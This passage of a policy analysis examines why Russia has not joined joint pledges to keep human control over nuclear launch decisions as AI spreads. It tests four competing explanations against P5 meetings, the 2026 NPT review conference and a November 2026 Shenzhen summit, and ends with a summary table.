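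Accounts of closed P5 talks about AI in nuclear command seem to contradict the view that Russia will not work on nuclear risks within the group, but mostly because of the name. The Strategic Foresight Group in India and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy have run what they call the Normandy P5 Initiative since 2021. It brings together "non-government experts" from the five countries, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024). Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) records that the organisers consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors separately.

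| Date | Place | Who took part | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Geneva | Non-government experts from the five states | Global risks, with one session on AI in nuclear command | Geneva Centre for Security Policy |
| 24 June 2024 | Online | Non-government experts from the five states | AI in nuclear command | Geneva Centre for Security Policy |
| July 2024 | Geneva | Officials of the five governments, at working level | Regular P5 consultations | James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies |
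| 4 December 2024 | Dubai | Officials of the five governments, at expert level | Nuclear doctrines | James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies |
| 4–6 December 2024 | Geneva | Political figures, military officers and specialists from the five states, at an unofficial roundtable | AI in nuclear command | Strategic Foresight Group |

On 4 December 2024, officials of the five governments discussed doctrine in Dubai while an unofficial group from the same countries discussed AI in Geneva. The Geneva group considered how to put the Biden–Xi statement on human control into practice, and proposed that human operators keep control of all nuclear decisions, including the assessment of an AI system's output. If a state used probabilistic AI to detect threats, the group wanted a second source of information for comparison. It regarded transparency as ideal but hard to achieve, because governments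 would need to verify one another's claims and no method of doing so seemed practical in the short term.

Participants in such a meeting can test ideas but cannot commit their governments. On official talks, the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), last reviewed in July, reports "no active discussions" among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. Countryman had put AI in nuclear command on his list of topics for the P5 in 2025, and urged the group to extend the Lima principle to all five members. His list also included subjects already under discussion, so it does not show that officials had never raised AI. They could have done so in their closed meetings under the heading of risk reduction.

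Strategic Simplicity's reading of the national report is therefore right about agreements, but too strong if it means that Russia will not talk. A European Leadership Network piece on Britain's role as chair of the group, a companion to Sokov's commentary, reports that Russia, and to a lesser extent China, resisted additional risk-reduction measures, though both had been willing "in recent months" to discuss more specific tools. The exchanges on doctrine consisted largely of formal presentations, which did little to test how one state might misread another.

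The meetings that continued after 2022 weaken the explanation that dialogue had been lost, but they do not refute it. Russia held the rotating chair of the P5 when Dean said in May 2024 that a human-control statement would be welcome in that group, and two months later it convened the other four members in Geneva. The chair can propose a topic, but the group works by consensus and any member can resist. Working-level officials would have needed their ministers' approval for a joint statement, but they could have prepared one sentence, using the text agreed in Lima as a draft.

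Russia also bears part of the responsibility for the lack of dialogue. Washington broke off the bilateral dialogue in 2022, but it offered to resume talks in 2023 and Russia declined. From then on the lack of dialogue was partly a result of Russian linkage, so it was not a wholly separate cause. Relations improved somewhat under Trump in 2025. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a "partial thaw" but found little sign at the end of the year that arms-control negotiations of any kind were near. If broken relations had been the only obstacle, the thaw should have brought at least a little progress on something as modest as a sentence on human control.

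### Moscow and Beijing

Russia's dialogue with China continued during the war. The two governments held consultations on the military use of AI in early 2024, months before Lima. According to the South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’*, the Russian side said the meeting had confirmed how close their approaches were and that they needed further cooperation. They agreed to coordinate more closely in the UN-backed expert group on autonomous weapons.

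The Chinese account of the same meeting mentioned artificial intelligence along with outer space and biosecurity, but not its military use. Beijing may have preferred a blander summary, or it may have been less eager than Moscow to appear as a partner on military AI. Either way, the difference shows that Russia, even if willing, could not have assumed that China would co-author a pledge.

In May 2025 Putin and Xi issued a joint statement on global strategic stability, in which they criticised the American Golden Dome. The statement was an obvious place for a sentence about human control, and China had already agreed to one with Biden. But the Arms Control Association's survey of nuclear-armed states' statements on human control cites no joint Russian–Chinese text. For China it quotes the Lima sentence and a November 2025 white paper, in which the government said that "all relevant weapons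 systems" should be under human control. For Russia it quotes two documents that Russia wrote alone, the national report and a December 2024 comment to the United Nations.

In its UN comment, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. A joint draft that used such phrases might have met the same objection. China's Lima sentence avoids those phrases, so Russia would probably have found it easier to accept.

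Linkage does not explain the lack of a Russian-Chinese statement either, since Russia has no dispute with China over a war or missile defence. Sokov describes their positions as closer than ever, and notes that Russia refrains from criticising China's reluctance to join arms-control talks. China had already made its statement with the United States, the country whose nuclear forces worry it most, and may have seen little to gain from repeating it with a friendly power. Russia would have won no concession from Washington by signing one, and might have seemed to be following Biden's lead. These are guesses about motives, but they do not depend on either government lacking a channel for talks.

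A narrower version of the loss-of-dialogue explanation is still plausible after this comparison. A human-control pledge is most useful between states that fear attack from each other, as Russia and the United States do. Russian officials may have thought that a statement with China would serve no purpose and that one with the West was unattainable. That would explain why neither joint statement exists, but not why Russia waited until 2026 to make its own.

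### AI at the 2026 review conference

The review conference that opened in New York on 27 April 2026 brought together officials of all five governments for four weeks. The national reports of Russia, the United States and France all addressed human control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration's report, issued in May, promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's survey. France's report recalled the P3 commitment of 2022.

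Countryman had urged the five to prepare a joint statement for the conference, as they had in 2015. Sokov expected none, because the group was dividing into a Western side and a Russian–Chinese one. According to a Citizen Portal summary, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had warned at a briefing that the review might not address military AI directly, since governments were discussing it in Geneva and elsewhere. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concluded that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons at all.

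The final document failed for reasons other than AI. The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that he would not put the eight-page draft forward because he saw no consensus. He gave as "a very important reason" a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Libby Flatoff and Daryl Kimball, for the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), that the American delegation insisted on that language. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document.

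Russia had less to do with this failure than with the one in 2022, when it blocked the document. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in a sympathetic account, reported that Belousov's delegation worked up to twenty hours a day looking for wording that everyone could accept. It also quoted Viktoria Karslieva of the Primakov Center, a Russian non-governmental organisation, who said that having no document was better for Russia than having one with politicised judgments. Ryabkov had said beforehand that any text would have to rest on "the lowest common denominator".

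A short sentence on human control might have met that description, given what the American, French and Russian governments had just written separately. But we can infer little from the conference about whether Russia would have accepted one, because the dispute over Iran would have prevented any final document from passing. The five could still have issued their own statement without other states' consent, as they did in 2015.

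Governments returned to the subject in Geneva in June, at the UN's informal exchange on AI in the military domain. Many participants said that humans must make decisions about nuclear weapons. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measures, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Participants also discussed voluntary measures, including a pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but reached no consensus on any option, binding or voluntary. Russia's objection to binding measures does not apply to the existing human-control pledges, which are all voluntary.

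## How the explanations fare against the Shenzhen summit and other states' conduct

Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). It was the first time the leaders of the three countries had met as a group. The meeting is a useful test because several conditions had changed. Putin was talking to an American president, China was the host, and Britain and France were absent. Russia had also published its own assurance about human control in March, so it could have agreed to a joint sentence on the subject without adopting a new policy.

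### What each explanation predicts

If Perimeter explains Russia's absence from the joint pledges, Russian officials should either stay silent about launch decisions or choose words that allow an officer to launch after the leaders are dead. They should also avoid talks on the subject, since foreign diplomats would ask how the system works.

If Russia dislikes Western authorship, it should be willing to state the same principle in its own words, or join others in stating it where the West is not in charge. A summit that China proposed and hosted is such a place, even with an American present.

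The strict form of linkage predicts that Russia will offer nothing at all until talks on wider disputes such as Ukraine, missile defence and the size of arsenals make progress. A looser form predicts only that Russia will sign nothing jointly, so Russia could still describe its own practice.

If the loss of dialogue is the reason, a joint text should follow once the leaders and their officials are meeting again. This prediction is hard to refute because it has no deadline. The best available comparison is the Lima sentence of 2024, which took American officials a couple of years to obtain from China, according to Pranay Vaddi.

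A summit without a human-control pledge would fit both the Perimeter and linkage explanations, so it could not distinguish between them. A pledge would have weakened both and supported the other two explanations.

### The reported talks on AI in nuclear command

About a week before the summit, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Beijing, Moscow and Washington were trying to agree a position on AI in the nuclear field. The Russian news site Nakanune summarised the report on 11 November, and the Azerbaijani newspaper Zerkalo relayed more of its detail. According to the Post's sources, officials had been consulting for weeks on the agenda and protocol of a possible leaders' meeting, concentrating on matters where they might reach consensus, "in particular" the role of AI in NC3. Working groups had discussed AI in critical weapons systems and a possible joint statement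 against nuclear war. One source added that China saw progress on nuclear and strategic questions as a way to steady its overall relations with the United States.

It is unclear what the three governments would have promised. Zerkalo and Nakanune both describe an agreement on controlling the use of AI in nuclear arsenals, which sounds like a limit on the technology. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a tabloid's retelling of the same report, describes an agreement to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That would have been close to the Lima sentence and easy to accept. A limit on AI anywhere in NC3 would have been much harder to accept, since the American command already uses machine learning to analyse data. If the officials were working on such a limit, their failure to agree would not show that any of them rejected human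 control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

An earlier story in the same newspaper is also a reason to treat the report with caution. In November 2023, before a meeting between Biden and Xi, the newspaper cited unidentified sources for a claim that the two presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) records the hopes this raised. The meeting led to talks on AI, but the two countries made no statement on human control until Lima, a year later, and that statement banned nothing. The sources seem to have known what the officials were discussing but misjudged how close they were to agreeing. Breaking Defense also observed that the newspaper had become more supportive of the Beijing government, so a leak to it may reflect what Chinese officials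 hoped for.

The same could be true of 2026. The sources were right that a joint statement against nuclear war was under discussion, but that was not hard to guess, because all three countries had joined one in January 2022.

### The text of the declaration

The English text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has a short preamble and four points. The three leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and warned the International Criminal Court against abusing its jurisdiction. In the fourth point they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They did not mention AI, human control or nuclear command in this text.

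The White House's version, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has the same omission as the Chinese one. The journalist Tom Ozimek reported that the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries published similar versions, which differed mainly in the order of the leaders and countries. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Putin, Xi and Trump adopt Peace Declaration in Shenzhen*, a point-by-point English summary from a Russian outlet, covers the same points and doesn't mention AI either.

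One newspaper account, Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit*, reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on trade, artificial intelligence and regional conflicts. The declaration contains no such pledge. The newspaper may have been describing the leaders' conversation, or it may have made a mistake.

Ronald Reagan used the sentence on nuclear war in his 1984 State of the Union address, and the United States and the Soviet Union adopted it jointly in Geneva the following year. The promise of a dialogue is newer, but it has no date, venue or agenda, as Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. Croucher contrasts it with the 1987 summit, when Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev could welcome an agreement to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control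 Association called the reaffirmation "positive" but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Putin acknowledged that the document set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

### What the leaders said about AI

At his press conference on the evening of the Shenzhen meeting, Putin said that the development of AI creates both opportunities and threats, and that "we also talked about this today" with Xi and Trump. As reported, he did not connect the threats to nuclear weapons. In his prepared remarks to the other two leaders, as published in Gândul's *Declarația integrală a lui Vladimir Putin la întâlnirea trilaterală de la Shenzhen*, he named terrorism and organised crime as common dangers and mentioned neither AI nor nuclear arms. He told reporters that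 a free discussion had followed the official statements, so AI may have come up then.

A week later, the President of Russia told a conference on AI that the topic in Shenzhen was broad international cooperation, including in the social sphere. He was describing the APEC summit as a whole, to an audience interested in civilian uses of AI. But if the three leaders had come close to a statement on AI and nuclear command, the conference would have been a natural occasion to mention it.

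Trump's comment was no more specific. He told NBC that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were a good thing, but "guardrails" could refer to almost any rule about AI. That discussion took place before Putin joined them.

### Possible reasons for leaving out AI

The declaration contains no explanation of the omission, and neither do the remarks by Putin, Trump and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in The Korea Times' report. Any of the three governments could have had a motive for keeping the subject out.

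At the UN a year earlier, Russia had wanted mainly nuclear-armed states to discuss the nuclear uses of AI, and only as part of strategic stability. The Shenzhen meeting met much of this demand, since only nuclear-armed states took part and the leaders committed themselves to "maintaining strategic stability" in the preamble of the same text.

China refuses to negotiate over its arsenal, which it considers too small to compare with those of the United States and Russia. *La corsa della Cina alle armi nucleari e il ruolo dell'IA* (2026), a report by the Italian news agency AGI, puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, against roughly 1,800 that the United States and Russia each have deployed, with thousands more in storage. Chinese officials might have feared that a text on nuclear command would lead to questions about their forces. But Xi had accepted a sentence on human control in Lima,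 and it had not led to such questions.

The United States said in 2025 that it feared "a global governance regime" for AI. It could therefore have preferred to leave AI out of a joint declaration, even while it continued to promise human control unilaterally.

It is also possible that nobody objected. The trilateral meeting lasted about 90 minutes according to Croucher and about 70 according to Gulf News, and the leaders approved a text of barely a page. Officials in three capitals had to agree on every word, and they may have kept only the sentences that needed little negotiation. All three governments had already published some version of the human-control principle, so it should have been among those sentences, and an objection to the principle itself is unlikely. A dispute over how far to go beyond it, or lack of interest, seems more probable. None of these possibilities justifies the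 claim that Russia blocked a pledge in Shenzhen.

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, suggests that states may find it easier to agree on AI and nuclear weapons than on other nuclear issues, because concern about AI has already produced some momentum. On that view, the subject would have suited the summit. The paper also identifies several obstacles, including governments' wish to stay flexible while they are still adopting a new technology. All three countries share that wish, which would lead each to prefer a vague text or none.

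### China's change of position in 2024

China is the closest comparison with Russia. It did not sign the Seoul declaration, which used the wide formula, in September 2024, but two months later Xi agreed to the narrow one with Biden. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, treats the agreement as a big victory for Biden, and so as a Chinese concession, after months in which China had reportedly resisted any engagement on nuclear arms.

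Other evidence suggests that China's position changed more slowly and by less. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told Breaking Defense in November 2023 that China had signalled interest in joining discussions on rules for AI, and that the White House wanted to engage it on limiting AI's role in nuclear command. Vaddi's recollection of a long negotiation fits this. China was probably already considering the narrow sentence when it declined the Seoul text, so it may not have changed its mind about the principle between September and November. The Lima text was different, and China was one of its two authors, whereas in Seoul it would have been one of dozens of signatories to a document that American allies had organised.

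The United States said that it and China had a particular responsibility. Jake Sullivan told reporters that the agreement reflected their standing as leaders in AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). By this reasoning Russia was not an obvious third party, since few people would put it among those leaders. But Paul Dean's appeal six months earlier shows that Washington had wanted a Russian statement too.

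Beijing may also have had a military motive. AGI reports that civilian and military Chinese researchers have studied how AI could help the United States process surveillance data and so weaken China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They worry that the American lead in advanced chips will make it hard to keep up. This gives Beijing a reason to want American restraint in military AI, though the Lima sentence would provide little of it, because a human can decide whether to launch while software searches for Chinese submarines and missiles. The Chinese foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment at the time, according to Asia Financial, so these motives are inferences from what Chinese specialists write.

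China accepted the sentence while still refusing to negotiate over its arsenal. This matters most for explaining Russia's absence, because it shows that a government can hold out on wider arms control and still agree to this one principle. China's example also suggests that a non-Western nuclear power may avoid a text written by Western governments but accept similar words in one it wrote with Washington. The agreement took prolonged contact between China and the United States, which Russia and the United States did not have in those years.

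In September 2026 American and Chinese security experts proposed safeguards for military AI that build on the principle Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). They were concerned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave one government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. Their dialogue helps inform official discussions, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Russia is not part of the dialogue.

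### The Trump administration and the other nuclear-armed states

The Trump administration kept its predecessor's pledge, repeating it at the United Nations in October 2025, together with Britain and France, and in its national report of May 2026. Both texts use the wide wording, so American policy went further than anything Putin would have had to accept in Shenzhen.

The position of the four nuclear-armed states that the NPT does not recognize as nuclear-weapon states is less clear. None of them supported Resolution 80/23, and its preamble mentions no pledge by any of them. However, a government could have addressed the subject in a doctrine or speech that the resolution does not cite.

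Russia's absence looks a little less unusual beside this record. The five nuclear-weapon states can form ten pairs, and the P3 paper and the Lima statement cover four of them. Neither text pairs China with Britain or France. Russia is still the only one of the five with no joint pledge, but such pledges are the exception among nuclear-armed states, and have come about only between allies or after long talks between the United States and China. None of the existing pledges is binding. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

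### The predictions after Shenzhen

**Perimeter.** This explanation predicts the declaration's silence, but the United States and China were equally silent, and neither is known to have such a system to protect. The reported agenda is more informative. If the South China Morning Post's sources were right, Russian officials spent weeks discussing AI in nuclear command, a subject that a government anxious about Perimeter ought to avoid. A defender of the explanation could reply that Perimeter needs no AI, so a promise about AI would suit Moscow very well. That reply is sound, but it makes Perimeter a reason for Russia to sign such a promise rather than refuse it.

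**Western framing.** If Russia's complaint was about Western leadership, Shenzhen should have been the easiest place for it to join a pledge. Putin credited Xi with the initiative for the meeting and called China's role decisive. Russia helped write the declaration and had already stated the principle of human control in its own words in March. The absence of that principle from the declaration counts against the explanation, although someone other than Russia may have left it out. The United States was also a co-author, so Russia might still have seen human control as an American theme. But then it is hard to say what would satisfy Russia other than a text with no American involvement, and Russia and China have not published one of those either.

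The evidence for the linkage explanation is mixed. The wider talks had not advanced and, as the explanation predicts, no human-control pledge appeared. The three leaders announced no negotiations on arsenals, and none accepted a limit on the growth of his own. Moscow's complaints also continued. In May 2025 Russia and China accused the United States of raising the risk of nuclear war (Liu, *China and Russia accuse US of raising risk of nuclear war*). A year later they jointly warned of "serious negative consequences" from the American missile shield (South China Morning Post, *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses clear threat*). Two days before the summit, InoSMI, a Russian site that translates the foreign press, carried a Hong Kong commentary that proposed five steps to reduce the nuclear threat and suggested that the shield could deepen mistrust among the three countries.

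Yet Putin signed a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks with the president who had ordered that shield. Six months earlier, Andrey Belousov had insisted that the powers first remove the root causes of their conflicts. The published Shenzhen text contains no such condition. Russia also accepted a dialogue without Britain and France, although it had demanded their inclusion in arms-control talks. Strict linkage cannot explain this, but a looser version can, because a promise to talk is not yet a measure, and Sergei Ryabkov had said in April that Russia was open to dialogue. On that version, the human-control sentence would have been a small concession and the promise of dialogue none at all. That is odd, because Russia had already made the human-control concession by itself in March.

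**Lost dialogue.** The leaders produced a joint nuclear text at Shenzhen, which supports the general idea that such texts depend on contact. They did not produce a human-control pledge, which shows that contact alone is not enough. Trump and Putin had also met earlier in Trump's second term, in Anchorage. A single summit is a short trial, though, since the Lima sentence came a year after newspapers first predicted it. Putin told reporters that the discussion had created conditions for further agreements, in this format or another, and that there had been mutual understanding, if not agreement, on some subjects.

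The follow-up to the summit would be a better test of these explanations. Wang Yi said that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, and Xi called for regular high-level exchanges and stronger crisis prevention, according to JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit*. Trump and Xi were likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida within weeks, and Putin said he would consider attending. If the promised dialogue takes place and human control is still not on the agenda, the loss of dialogue will become a much weaker explanation. If a joint sentence on human control appears while the war in Ukraine and the dispute over missile defence continue, the linkage explanation will be in doubt.

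The table compares the four explanations with the main events since 2024. Some marks are weaker than others, because the row on the reported talks depends on unnamed sources and the mark for China's conduct under Western framing is based only on an analogy.

| Event | Perimeter | Western framing | Linkage | Lost dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2026: Russia publishes no comparable assurance after the American appeal | For: silence is what it predicts | Against: Russia could have used its own words at any time | For: the wider talks were stalled | Neutral: a state needs no partner to describe its own practice |
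| November 2024: China agrees the Lima sentence after declining the Seoul text | Neutral: it has no bearing on a Russian system | For: China avoided a Western-led text and accepted one it co-wrote | Against: China agreed while refusing talks on its arsenal | For: long contacts came first, and Russia had none like them |
| December 2025: Russia votes against Resolution 80/23 | Neutral: states without such a system also voted against | Against: Mexico wrote the text and the P3 opposed it | For: Russia objected to separating AI from strategic stability | Against: Russia could support the text without any talks with the West |
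| March 2026: Russia gives its own assurance | Against: the wording invites questions about the system | For: the same principle in Russia's own words | Against: Russia attached no condition to it, though the looser form allows this | Neutral: Russia needed no partner |
| November 2026: three-way talks on AI in NC3, as reported | Against: Russia discussed a subject it should avoid | For: Russia took part in a Chinese-hosted process | Against: the wider disputes were unsettled | For: the talks came once contacts had resumed |
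| 19 November 2026: the declaration omits human control | Neutral: all three governments were silent | Against: the setting suited Russia and the sentence is still missing | For: the wider talks had not advanced | Against: the leaders met and agreed a nuclear text without it |
| 19 November 2026: the declaration promises dialogue on nuclear risks | Neutral: a general promise does not touch launch procedures | For: Russia joined a nuclear text that the West did not lead | Against: Russia agreed without a settlement on Ukraine or missile defence | For: a meeting of leaders produced a joint text |
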